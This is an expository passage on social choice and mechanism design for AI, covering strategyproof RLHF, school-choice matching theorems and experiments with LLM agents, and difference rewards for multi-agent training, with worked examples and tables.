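Cycles may arise because a judge applies different criteria to different pairs. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed cyclic training data this way, for instance by comparing one pair of answers on honesty and the next on helpfulness. This shows that switching criteria can cause cycles, but not how often it does.

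In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) measured how often criteria conflict in this way. They treated performance metrics as voters that rank language models on each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On formal logic, a majority of the three metrics (accuracy, speed and brevity) ranked GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. Across many sets of models and metrics, however, majority voting produced a consistent ranking in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings.

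| Metrics that vote | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The metrics were almost always single-peaked when they all measured accuracy. They were single-peaked much less often when they measured different things, which is also when the choice of voting rule matters most. Even then, majorities were consistent about twice as often as the metrics were single-peaked. Single-peakedness is sufficient for consistent majorities but not necessary, so a designer whose data are not single-peaked should still check for cycles directly.

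### Honest feedback from labelers

The labelers who compare answers for RLHF may care how the finished model behaves, and so have a reason to misreport their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that labelers can benefit from misreporting under existing methods that learn each labeler's rewards separately. They assume that a labeler's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features.

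In one of their examples, labeler 1 cares only about the first of two features and labeler 2 only about the second, each with a weight of 1. Answer a has half a unit of each feature. Answer b has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both labelers report honestly, a method that adds up their rewards chooses a, for a welfare of 1. If labeler 1 falsely reports a weight of −1 on the second feature, the two labelers' weights on it cancel out and the method chooses b. Labeler 1's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while welfare falls from 1 to 0.75.

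Preventing this can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, or a tenth with ten labelers. The proof turns an election into a training problem and applies a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for randomized voting rules. A method that always follows one labeler does badly when everyone else wants the opposite, and a method that only chooses between two fixed answers does badly when both are worthless.

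They avoid this result with a domain restriction: they assume the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Their method estimates each labeler's weights and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights still plausible given the data.

If a feature can range from −1 to 1 and the weights are known, this method sets the feature to 1 when the median weight is positive and to −1 when the median is negative. A labeler who wants more of the feature already has a positive weight, so exaggerating it does not change the result. The example with two labelers violates the restriction because more of the first feature means less of the second.

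Because the method estimates the weights, it is only approximately strategyproof. With d features and n comparisons from each labeler, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover the range of possible policies. With k labelers, one part of the welfare loss scales with k√(d/n) and another with √(d/k), so the loss approaches zero with enough labelers and enough comparisons from each.

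The second part disappears only if the median weight approaches the mean weight as more labelers join, which may not happen in a skewed population. If two-thirds of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and the rest give it −10, the median stays at 1 however many labelers there are, while the mean is about −2.7. The method then maximises a feature that lowers total welfare.

### Choosing a model by its effects on people

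Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that utility is a weighted sum of features, but they describe a model by its effects on people instead of its parameters. Suppose a model has to choose between two answers to a question, and the first has one unit more of a single feature. If the model gives the first answer with probability p, its *impact* is p − ½, which measures how much more of the feature it delivers than a coin toss would. For many questions and features, the impact is a vector, the average of these differences over all the questions the model faces:

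ψ = average of (feature difference between the two answers) × (p − ½)

A person's welfare is the sum of the entries in ψ, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. Suppose there is one feature and one question. Ana has a weight of 10, and Bob and Carla each have a weight of −1. If the model always gives the first answer, its impact (the single entry in ψ) is ½, so Ana gains 5, Bob and Carla lose 0.5 each, and total welfare is 4.

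The main theorem is that the achievable impacts form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two achievable impacts is achievable too. Each impact inside the boundary of the set corresponds to exactly one relevant setting of the model's parameters, and a model can get as close to the boundary as its developer likes. Welfare is a complicated function of those parameters but a linear function of the impact. A developer can therefore find the best impact by solving a standard linear optimisation problem, and then work back to the model that produces it.

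The same description also gives a family of strategyproof rules called *voting by issues*. People vote on each question for the answer they prefer, and an extra vote for an answer never makes the model less likely to give it. Nobody gains by voting against their preference, because each vote affects only one question and a person's welfare is a sum over questions. One such rule is *random dictatorship*, which answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. A single model can have the same average effect on everyone as this rule, so the developer does not have to build a model for each person.

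These rules ignore how strongly people feel. Under random dictatorship, Ana decides only a third of the time, so the impact is ⅓ − ½, or −⅙. Ana loses 1.67 and the others gain 0.17 each, so total welfare is −1.33 instead of 4. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can fall below any fraction of the best possible welfare, however small.

They also prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools all labels without recording who gave them, has the same effect as answering each question the way a randomly chosen labeler would. This result requires the training questions to match those the model later faces. If labelers also always choose the answer they prefer, RLHF is a form of voting by issues and is strategyproof.

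This result is compatible with the finding that RLHF rewards dishonesty, because the two concern different procedures. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues studied learn the size of each person's weights, which people can exaggerate, whereas a pooled label records only which answer somebody chose. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that the model gives each answer with the probability that the fitted scores imply. Like the Borda result, their proof uses an equation that matches predicted wins to actual wins. If the developer then trains the model always to give the highest-scoring answer, that answer is a Borda winner, and people can again gain by misreporting.

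A developer can also limit harm directly by setting a minimum for each person's welfare. The problem remains linear, and its solution gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. If nobody may lose more than 0.25 in the example with Ana, the model can give the first answer at most 75 per cent of the time, and welfare falls from 4 to 2. If nobody may lose anything, the model has to give each answer half the time, and welfare falls to 0.

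Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas for self-driving cars and answers from language models. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which option was better and differed over how much it mattered. If everyone agreed on the better option in every case, voting by issues would lose no welfare. People disagreed more about the dilemmas and the language model answers, but even there random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, far less than in the worst case.

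Some of the 2,387 people who compared language models' answers did worse than they would have under coin tosses, whether the rule maximised welfare, followed RLHF or used random dictatorship. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare limited these losses, but raising the minimum lowered average welfare, mainly because of the few people it protected. The calculation summarised each answer by 15 features. If these leave out something people care about, the minimum protects only the part of their welfare that the features capture.

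## When can priorities be respected without making people worse off?

School districts cannot use prices to decide who gets places at popular public schools. The survey *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) explains that this makes the assignment rule critical. Many districts ask families to rank schools and give each student a priority at each school, based on factors such as whether a sibling attends it or the family lives nearby.

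The procedural objective is to respect these priorities. A student has *justified envy* if they would rather attend a school that has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. The outcome objective is Pareto efficiency among the students. The schools' rankings represent claims the district has granted to students, so they do not count as the schools' interests.

### Three students and two schools

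Schools A and B have one seat each. The district ranks the students in the order i, j, k at school A and k, i, j at school B. Student i prefers B to A, k prefers A to B, and j wants only A.

*Deferred acceptance*, which Gale and Shapley published in 1962, works in rounds. Each student applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and the schools compare them with the students they are already keeping. The places become final once there are no more rejections. In the example:

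1. Student i applies to B, while j and k apply to A. School A keeps j and rejects k.
2. Student k applies to B, which keeps k and rejects i.
3. Student i applies to A, which keeps i and rejects j.

So i gets A, k gets B and j gets nothing. If a first choice is worth 2, a second choice 1 and no place 0, welfare is 2. Students i and k would both gain by swapping, which would raise welfare to 4 and leave j no worse off. But j has higher priority at A than k, so j would then have justified envy. Every other assignment also creates justified envy, and none has welfare above 4, so the price of procedure is 2.

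Deferred acceptance never creates justified envy, because a full school replaces a student only with one of higher priority, so every student it rejects has lower priority than every student it finally admits. Each student also does at least as well under deferred acceptance as in any other assignment without justified envy. So if any assignment without justified envy is Pareto efficient, it is the one deferred acceptance produces.

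*Top trading cycles* puts efficiency first. An arrow runs from each student to their favourite school, and from each school to the student with the highest priority there. Some of these arrows must form a loop. Each student in the loop takes a seat at the school their arrow points to and leaves, and the process repeats with the remaining students and seats. In the example, the loop runs from A to i, from i to B, from B to k, and from k back to A. Student i gets B, k gets A, and j has justified envy.

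The result is efficient because students in the first loop get their favourite schools and later students get their favourites among the remaining seats, so nobody can do better without taking a seat from somebody who left earlier. Both procedures are strategyproof for students. *Minimizing Justified Envy in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroglu, Che and colleagues, 2017) proves that when every school has one seat, no other efficient and strategyproof rule has less justified envy than top trading cycles. Here, one rule has less justified envy than another if its cases of justified envy are always among the other's.

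Whether such trades are acceptable depends on why the district grants priorities. If it gives siblings priority so they can attend the same school, a family that trades this priority for a seat elsewhere defeats the purpose. Boston's school committee raised a similar objection in 2005 and chose deferred acceptance. New Orleans adopted top trading cycles in 2012 and switched to deferred acceptance a year later, partly because of how the earlier method treated priorities.

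A district could instead cancel priorities that don't benefit the students who hold them. Student j's application to A displaced k, who displaced i, who then displaced j. *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* finds and removes such applications, then runs the procedure again. Students i and k then get their first choices, and j still has no place. The adjustment resembles the waivable rights in Chang's answer to Sen, but the resulting rule is not strategyproof. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient and strategyproof rule always picks the efficient assignment without justified envy when one exists, so this kind of loss is unavoidable.

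### Acyclic priorities

Ergin (2002), in *Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities*, showed that this conflict never arises, whatever the students want, exactly when the priorities contain no *cycle*. A cycle consists of two schools, x and y, and three students, i, j and k, such that x ranks i above j and j above k, while y ranks k above i. A cycle also requires enough competition for seats. *Fair and Efficient Student Placement with Couples* (Klaus and Klijn, 2006) states this condition as follows: other students who rank above j at x must be able to fill all but one of the seats at x, and a separate group who rank above i at y must be able to fill all but one of the seats at y. The example contains a cycle, with A as x and B as y, and needs no other students because each school has only one seat.

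Ergin's theorem states that deferred acceptance is efficient for all student preferences if and only if the priorities contain no cycle. The "only if" direction follows from the example. Given any cycle, suppose i, j and k have the preferences described above, the other students in the two groups want only x or only y, and nobody else wants either school. Deferred acceptance then leaves i and k wanting to swap.

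For the other direction, suppose that each school has one seat and that two students would gain by swapping their final schools. Suppose also that students apply one at a time, which does not change the result. Let i be the student who reached their final school later, x that school, and k the other student. Since k prefers x to their own final school, k must already have applied to x and been rejected. School x was therefore holding another student, j, when i arrived. At x, j has higher priority than k and lower priority than i. At k's school, k must rank above i, since otherwise i would have justified envy. Together, these rankings form a cycle. Trades among more than two students take a longer argument. Narita (2021), in *Comment on "Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities"*, found that Ergin's proof needed two corrections and gave another proof that confirms the theorem.

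A district can check the condition without knowing students' preferences, but the condition is very strict. If two schools have 100 seats each, any student ranked 201st or lower at one school must be ranked within one place of that position at the other. Priorities based on a single exam satisfy this because every school then has the same list. With three students and two one-seat schools, half of all possible combinations of lists contain a cycle, and a third one-seat school raises the share to 81 per cent. *The Large and Likely Inefficiency of Stable Matching Mechanisms* (2024) shows that, with n students, n one-seat schools and independent random lists, the logarithm of the probability of having no cycle falls roughly as −n² log n. Cycles also become almost certain in large markets if priorities combine a common score with any fixed share of independent variation.

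Even when priorities contain no cycles, deferred acceptance guarantees only Pareto efficiency, not maximum total welfare. Suppose student i comes first on every priority list and values A at 5 and B at 4, while student j values A at 10 and B at 1. Student i gets A and student j gets B, for a total welfare of 6, although the opposite assignment would give 14.

Top trading cycles can create justified envy even when Ergin's condition holds. Suppose school B in the original example has two seats. The example then has no cycle in Ergin's sense, because there is no fourth student to fill the extra seat. Deferred acceptance places i and k at B and j at A, for a welfare of 5. Top trading cycles still lets i and k trade, although i could have entered B without trading. Student j loses the seat at A to k, and welfare is 4.

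Kesten (2006), in *On two competing mechanisms for priority-based allocation problems*, found the stricter form of acyclicity under which the two procedures always agree. Under this condition, if school A has one seat and ranks students i, j and k in that order, no other school may rank k above both i and j, however many seats it has. Top trading cycles respects priorities under all student preferences if and only if the same condition holds.

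Acyclicity is still necessary when couples apply together, but it is no longer sufficient, because each partner may care about where the other goes. Klaus and Klijn show that, with one position of each type, the priority lists must also never rank anyone between the two partners.

Districts often give many students equal priority and break ties by lottery, which can create a conflict that the priorities themselves do not require. In the original example, suppose A ranks j and k equally and the lottery puts j first. Deferred acceptance again leaves i and k wanting to swap, but the swap would now violate nobody's real priority. Erdil and Kumano (2019), in *Efficiency and Stability under Substitutable Priorities with Ties*, develop a method for finding such improvements. The method also covers some admission rules that cannot be written as a ranking of individuals, such as a preference for a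 mixed group over a uniform one. Their main condition, *substitutability*, is a version of gross substitutes without prices. Without ties, it means that a school that admits a student from a large pool would still admit that student if other applicants withdrew.

### Preferences that match priorities

A cycle in the priorities does no harm if students want the places for which they have priority. If student i preferred A in the original example, i would take A and k would take B. Student k would still prefer A, but i would have no reason to trade. *Respecting priorities versus respecting preferences in school choice* (Cantillon, Chen and Pereyra, 2024) therefore restricts the combination of preferences and priorities.

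A student and a school are a *mutually best pair* if the school is the student's favourite among those with seats left and the student's priority is high enough for one of those seats. The basic version of their condition requires that one can keep matching such pairs, removing the student and the seat each time, until every student has a place or has run out of acceptable schools. The original example fails this condition at the first step because school A's top student, i, wants B, and B's top student, k, wants A.

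The generalised version first removes choices that cannot matter. A student who is certain of a seat at one school will never need a school they like less, so one can delete the less preferred schools from the student's list and the student from those schools' lists. This may make other students certain of a seat, so the deletions continue until no more are possible.

For example, Ana ranks three one-seat schools in the order Ash, Cedar, Birch. Bob ranks Birch above Ash, and Carla wants only Cedar. Ash ranks Bob above Ana, Birch ranks Ana above Bob, and Cedar ranks Ana above Carla. All three students can have their first choice, but no student and school rank each other first, so there is no mutually best pair to start with. However, Ana is certain of a seat at Cedar because it ranks her first, so one can delete Birch, which she likes less, from her list. Bob is then certain of Birch and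 no longer needs Ash, which makes Ana certain of Ash. She no longer needs Cedar, so Carla can have it.

Cantillon and colleagues prove that, under the generalised condition, exactly one assignment has no justified envy and that it is efficient. The first student in the sequence must get their favourite remaining school, or they would have justified envy. The same then applies to the next student, and so on. No student can get a school they prefer without taking a seat from someone earlier in the sequence.

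The condition is also necessary whenever only one assignment has no justified envy and that assignment is efficient. Suppose the matching of mutually best pairs stops with some students left. After the deletions, each remaining student is certain of a seat at no more than one school. If the remaining schools offer their seats to their highest-priority students, nobody gets two offers, and everybody who gets one accepts. The result has no justified envy, so it must be the unique, efficient assignment. At least one student therefore gets their favourite remaining school, since otherwise a group of students could all gain by trading. That student and school are a mutually best pair, which contradicts the assumption that none was left.

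When several assignments have no justified envy, one of them may be efficient even though the condition fails. If j is removed from the original example, deferred acceptance gives i and k their first choices. Giving them their second choices also creates no justified envy, because each has the lower priority at the school they would prefer. A version of deferred acceptance in which schools make the offers selects this worse assignment. There can be no cycle with only two students, so Ergin's condition holds, but it ensures only that some assignment without justified envy is efficient, not that all of them are. Under the condition of Cantillon and colleagues, only one assignment respects priorities, and it is efficient.

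The condition can hold when a district ranks students by a basic score that is the same at every school, plus bonus points at particular schools, perhaps for living nearby. Iimura and Isogaya (2025), in *Efficient stable matching in school choice*, show that deferred acceptance and top trading cycles agree if no student prefers a school where they have fewer bonus points to one where they have more. A harmful loop would have to alternate between moving to a student with more points at the same school and moving to a school that the same student prefers. The total number of points would rise at each change of student and never fall at a change of school, so the loop could not return to its starting point. They add that a district can align bonuses with preferences by letting students decline bonuses they don't want.

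### Five cities and simulated markets

Cantillon and colleagues compared results from five cities. The last column gives the share of students who would have justified envy under top trading cycles.

| City and schools | Main sources of priority | Justified envy |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, all levels | Siblings, neighbourhood | 6.8% |
| Ghent, elementary | Siblings and staff, then distance | 9.2% |
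| New Orleans, elementary to middle | Siblings, catchment area | 13% |
| New York, high school | Varies by school | 44% |
| Budapest, secondary | Grades, central exam, schools' own tests or interviews | 64% |

They attribute the differences to how well priorities match what families want. Parents of young children tend to value a short journey and a sibling at the same school, and elementary schools often give priority for both. Secondary schools are more specialised and may each rank applicants by different criteria. This explanation fits the figures, but the cities differ in many other ways. There is also little direct evidence that parents' preferences change with the level of schooling, apart from one New Orleans study that found stronger preferences for siblings and proximity among elementary applicants.

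These percentages measure the justified envy that an efficient assignment would create, not what students lose when a district respects priorities. In New York, at least 5.45 per cent of students could have gained by trading places after deferred acceptance, compared with the 44 per cent who had justified envy under top trading cycles. In Ghent, fewer than 1 per cent could have gained.

Cantillon and colleagues also simulated markets with 1,000 students and 50 schools of 20 seats each. Students' preferences depended on how well they matched a school (for example, how close they were to it), the school's general quality, and individual taste. Schools' priorities depended on the same match, a score common to all schools, and random variation at each school. The researchers averaged the results over 21 weights for the match in preferences and 21 in priorities, with 1,000 markets for each combination.

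| Individual taste in preferences | Random part of priorities | Deferred acceptance efficient | Basic condition holds | Generalised condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0% | 5% | 73.9% | 64.4% | 72.3% |
| 0% | 10% | 15.6% | 12.2% | 15.1% |
| 25% | 0% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| 25% | 5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The generalised condition identifies most of the efficient markets in these rows, but agreement is fragile. Making 10 per cent of priorities random reduces the share of efficient markets from 100 per cent to 15.6 per cent. In the last row, nearly all the efficient markets come from the one weight in 21 (4.8 per cent) at which every school has the same priority list. The table does not measure the size of the loss, because a market with 1,000 students counts as inefficient even if only two would gain by swapping.

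### Parents and AI agents as applicants

The theorems assume that students report their preferences honestly under strategyproof rules. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) found that parents in a laboratory often misreported under every rule tested, including deferred acceptance, but the conflict between priorities and efficiency largely persisted. Deferred acceptance produced little justified envy but never a Pareto-efficient assignment. The efficiency-adjusted version doubled justified envy, and its efficiency gains were modest and uncertain.

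Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, gave similar tasks to language models. Each market had five applicants and five places. Agents represented both sides when they negotiated freely, but only the applicants when they submitted rankings to a central rule. The researchers used GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They described the market as one for jobs, high schools or nurseries, used five sets of preferences, and ran each combination 100 times. All agents knew everybody's preferences, which made it easier to work out when lying would get them a better match.

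Central rules generally did better than negotiation. Deferred acceptance produced an assignment without justified envy in at least 86 per cent of trials in every setting, compared with at most 60 per cent when agents negotiated with randomly chosen partners. Letting applicants choose in a random order, which ignores priorities, was efficient for applicants in at least 99 per cent of trials, compared with at most 46 per cent under negotiation with random partners. Agents did better when they could choose their negotiating partners, and in a few settings they matched the central rules.

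Hoshino and colleagues compared honesty with an earlier experiment on people, using the same instructions and two of the same sets of preferences:

| Rule | People who reported honestly | AI agents that reported honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | About 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | About 70% | 87% |

The agents were more honest under the strategyproof rule, as theory predicts, while people were more honest under the other rule. But Freer and colleagues found no significant difference in people's honesty between the rules, so this contrast between people and AI agents may depend on which human experiment one compares the agents with.

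Strategyproof rules did not always make the agents report honestly either. Under top trading cycles, Gemini agents' honesty rates were mostly between 70 and 90 per cent, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which is not strategyproof. In two sets of preferences, all three rules would have been efficient with honest reports, but with the agents' actual reports, deferred acceptance was efficient more often than the other two. A district that chose top trading cycles for its efficiency could therefore get efficient assignments less often than with deferred acceptance, even where the priorities and preferences created no conflict.

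Some agents named the rules or their best strategies unprompted, so they may have remembered published theory instead of working out the incentives. A simpler procedure would reduce the need to remember theory. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes one in which the program asks a student with top priority at a school whether that school is their favourite of those remaining. A student who says yes gets the seat immediately. This is the same step as matching a mutually best pair, and the student can see that a truthful yes secures their favourite remaining school without predicting what others will do.

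## When do agents acting separately reach a good joint result?

Agents that share a project often choose their own actions, without the kind of central rule that auctions, elections and school assignments use to turn people's reports into a decision. The procedural objective is then local, meaning that each agent should do whatever is best for its own reward, given what the others do. The outcome objective J depends on everyone's actions together. The agents are in a *Nash equilibrium* if none of them could gain by changing only its own action. The price of procedure is the gap between the highest possible J and J at the best equilibrium. Reaching an equilibrium guarantees the highest J only if every equilibrium achieves it.

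### Efforts that reinforce each other

Suppose two agents each decide whether to contribute to a project. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 contributes | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 contributes | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 does not | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent that contributes gains 1 if the other also contributes and loses 2 if the other does not. This game is *supermodular*, which means that when one agent raises its action, the others gain at least as much as before from raising theirs. If an agent makes several choices at once, these must reinforce each other in the same way. Donald Topkis introduced such games in 1979.

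The game has two equilibria. If both agents contribute, welfare is 8, the highest possible, so the price of procedure is zero. If neither contributes, welfare is 4, but an agent that started contributing alone would see its payoff drop from 2 to 0. Contributing is worthwhile for an agent only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to contribute, so two cautious agents can stay at the worse equilibrium indefinitely. A designer could fix this by promising a lone contributor 2.5. Contributing would then be better whatever the other agent did, so both would contribute and the designer would never have to pay.

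With more than two levels of effort, agents can approach an equilibrium gradually. Suppose each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 10, and an agent that chooses x while the other chooses y gets 2x + xy/2 − x²/2. Its best response is 2 + y/2. If both agents keep responding to each other's last choice, their efforts change as follows:

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
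| 10 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 4.375 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 |

The same thing happens in supermodular games generally. If every agent starts at its highest effort, the first best responses can only be lower or unchanged. Lower effort by others makes high effort less worthwhile, so each round of responses is no higher than the last, until efforts settle at an equilibrium. Efforts never fall below any equilibrium, because an agent's best response to higher efforts is at least as high as its best response to the equilibrium efforts. Adjustment from the highest efforts therefore ends at the highest equilibrium, and by the same reasoning, adjustment from the lowest efforts ends at the lowest equilibrium.

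Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that a wide range of learning processes in these games lead to play between the lowest and highest equilibria. Agents only need to eventually stop taking actions that the others' recent behaviour gives them no reason to take. If there is only one equilibrium, all these processes converge to it. In other kinds of games, some of the same processes can cycle forever.

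When each agent benefits from the others' efforts, the highest equilibrium is the best one for every agent. An agent there could switch to the effort it would make in a lower equilibrium and still do at least as well as it would in that equilibrium, because the others are doing more. It chooses not to switch, so it must already be doing at least as well.

But the best equilibrium may be far from the best result. In the effort example, each agent gets 8 at the only equilibrium, where both choose 4. If both chose 10, each would get 20, so the price of procedure is 24. This loss occurs because each agent ignores how its effort benefits the other. Milgrom and Roberts point out that this is typical of games with smooth payoffs. If everyone benefits from others' efforts and the highest equilibrium is below the maximum effort, everyone could gain if all did more.

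Arms races are supermodular too. Suppose two countries get 3 each if neither arms and 1 each if both do, while a country that arms alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Arming leaves a country 1 worse off if its rival is unarmed and 1 better off if its rival is armed, so there are two equilibria, one where neither arms and one where both do. Because each country suffers from the other's arms, the higher equilibrium, where both arm, is the worse of the two for both countries. In a version by Milgrom and Roberts, countries build up arms over many periods, and there is only one equilibrium, which almost any sensible learning process reaches. Both countries have the same stock of arms in it, so neither has gained an advantage over the other for the money it spent.

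Whether a joint result is good also depends on whose interests J includes. When firms sell goods that can replace each other, a price rise by one firm often makes it more profitable for another to raise its price too. The firms then all prefer the equilibrium with the highest prices, while their customers prefer the one with the lowest.

Sharing an objective is not enough either. Milgrom and Roberts describe a team of managers who all want to maximise their firm's profit and whose decisions reinforce each other. The best plan is an equilibrium, but if there are other equilibria, the managers may get stuck at a worse one. The same could happen with the new message format discussed earlier if different coding agents maintained the two programs, since neither would have a reason to switch first.

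### Groups that nobody wants to leave

Agents may also be free to leave a project and work in smaller groups. Suppose each of three agents produces nothing alone, any pair produces 2, and all three produce 6. Total output is highest if they stay together, and the procedural objective is to pay each agent the amount it adds. If they join one at a time, the first adds 0, the second 2 and the third 4, so the payments add up to 6. The first two agents receive a total of 2, the same as they could earn as a pair, and the other two pairs receive 4 and 6. No group gains by leaving, so this division is in the core, as defined for auctions above.

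Lloyd Shapley showed in 1971 that these payments are in the core for every order of arrival if the game is *convex*, meaning that an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group inside it. Moldovanu and Winter think "convex" may be misleading and suggest "games of increasing returns" as a more informative name.

*Cores of Convex Games* (Oyama, 2023) gives a short proof. In any group that might leave, each member received the value it added when it joined those who had already arrived. If only the group's members had come, in the same order, each would have joined a smaller set and added no more than it actually did. The group's payments therefore add up to at least what it could produce alone.

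The order of arrival is often arbitrary, and in this example it determines whether an agent gets 0 or 4. The *Shapley value* removes this dependence by averaging an agent's contribution over all possible orders. Here each agent arrives first, second and third equally often, so each gets 2. Every pair then receives 4, more than the 2 it could earn on its own. In a convex game, the Shapley value is in the core, because an average of divisions that satisfy every group also satisfies every group.

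If pairs could produce 4 instead of 2, the game would no longer be convex. The second agent to arrive would add 4 and the third only 2. If each agent were paid what it added, the first and third would receive 2 between them and could earn 4 by leaving together. The Shapley value would still give each agent 2, so each pair would receive the 4 it could earn by leaving. A stable division therefore doesn't require convexity. But if pairs could produce 5, no division would be stable. The three pairs' payments would need to total at least 15 to keep every pair from leaving, but they would total only 12, because the agents have 6 to divide and each belongs to two pairs. If a pair then left, total output would fall from 6 to 5.

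### Rewards that follow the common objective

A game is a *potential game* if it has a single function of all the agents' actions, called the potential, that changes by the same amount as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the theory in a 1996 paper. If there are finitely many actions and agents take turns making changes that benefit them, each change raises the potential, so the changes must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

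The potential need not match welfare. In the first example, it can be set to 0 if neither agent contributes, −2 if one does and −1 if both do. The differences between these values match each agent's loss of 2 from contributing first and gain of 1 from contributing second. The potential is highest when neither contributes, although welfare is highest when both do.

A designer who controls the agents' rewards can make J itself the potential. One way is to give every agent the whole of J as its reward. Another is the *difference reward*, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed for teams of learning agents:

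Dᵢ = J(a) − J(a₋ᵢ, c)

Here a is the actions of all the agents, a₋ᵢ is the actions of everyone except agent i, and c is a fixed default action for agent i, such as doing nothing. The second term does not depend on agent i's action, so any change in that action changes Dᵢ and J by the same amount. VCG payments make honesty worthwhile for the same reason. The best joint result is always an equilibrium under these rewards, so the price of procedure is zero.

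In the effort example, J is the sum of the two payoffs, 2(x + y) − (x − y)²/2. With difference rewards, each agent's best response is to do 2 more than the other, up to the limit of 10. Agents that start at 0 move to 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 10, and J reaches 40 instead of 16. This result is guaranteed here, and more generally, every equilibrium is optimal if actions are numbers within fixed ranges and J is smooth and concave, because J then has no peaks lower than the highest one.

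Without such a condition, agents can still get stuck in a worse equilibrium. In the first example, J is 4 if neither agent contributes, and one contribution lowers it to 3, so difference rewards don't remove this equilibrium. They do make it easier to escape. An agent now earns 5 for contributing when the other also contributes, so contributing is worthwhile if the probability that the other will contribute is above one-sixth, compared with two-thirds before.

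Potentials of this kind depend on the agents' actions, but reward designers also use potentials that depend on states. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues contrast these state potentials with difference rewards, which measure an agent's contribution. They explain that state potentials require knowledge of the particular problem and leave the equilibria unchanged.

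Giving every agent the whole of J as its reward creates the same incentives as difference rewards, but it is harder to learn from because each agent's reward also depends on what the others do, which can hide the effect of its own actions. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tested this on a problem in which agents repeatedly choose which night of the week to go to a bar, and the total value depends on attendance each night. Difference rewards led to optimal performance. The shared reward took 6,500 weeks to converge when all seven nights counted equally, over 30 times as long as difference rewards, and 1,250 weeks when only one night counted, over four times as long. Agents that received a share of the value of their own night did badly, and got worse as they learned, because they crowded into the same night.

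### Credit in teams of language models

Difference rewards and related methods are now used to train teams of language models, to decide which model deserves credit for a correct answer. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on mathematics. One model, the Thinker, writes out reasoning, and the other, the Solver, uses it to answer the question. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the score the Solver gets alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets no credit, whereas a shared reward would encourage it to keep writing useless reasoning. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver's credit is a mixture of the team's score and its own.

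The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on two sets of competition problems.

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, counterfactual credit | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

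The gains on MATH500 are small but consistent. The changes on AMC23 are larger, but that benchmark has only 40 problems, and one model got worse on it. Another model, Olmo 3 7B, was trained with a different algorithm and scored lower on MATH500 with counterfactual credit (84.4) than with the shared reward (87.0). The new method used more computation, so the comparison slightly favours it.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, estimate the value of an agent's message by returning to the moment before it, substituting another message that the same agent might have written, and running the rest of the team's work again. They compare each message's average result with the average for the alternatives. This estimate is unbiased if the record of the run contains everything that affects what happens next, but it may be biased if, for example, an agent has changed a website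 that the researchers cannot restore. Removing the agent may not be the right comparison. They argue that it measures the value of the agent's presence, not the value of the particular message. It also leaves the other agents with a gap in their input that they might never see otherwise.

With four runs per message, this method's rankings of alternative messages correlated at 0.69 with a reference based on 16 runs. Two such references correlated at only 0.73 with each other, which left little room for improvement. A model trained to predict the value of messages reached 0.29. When Chen and colleagues used their method to train a two-agent team, the team scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than the better of two existing methods.

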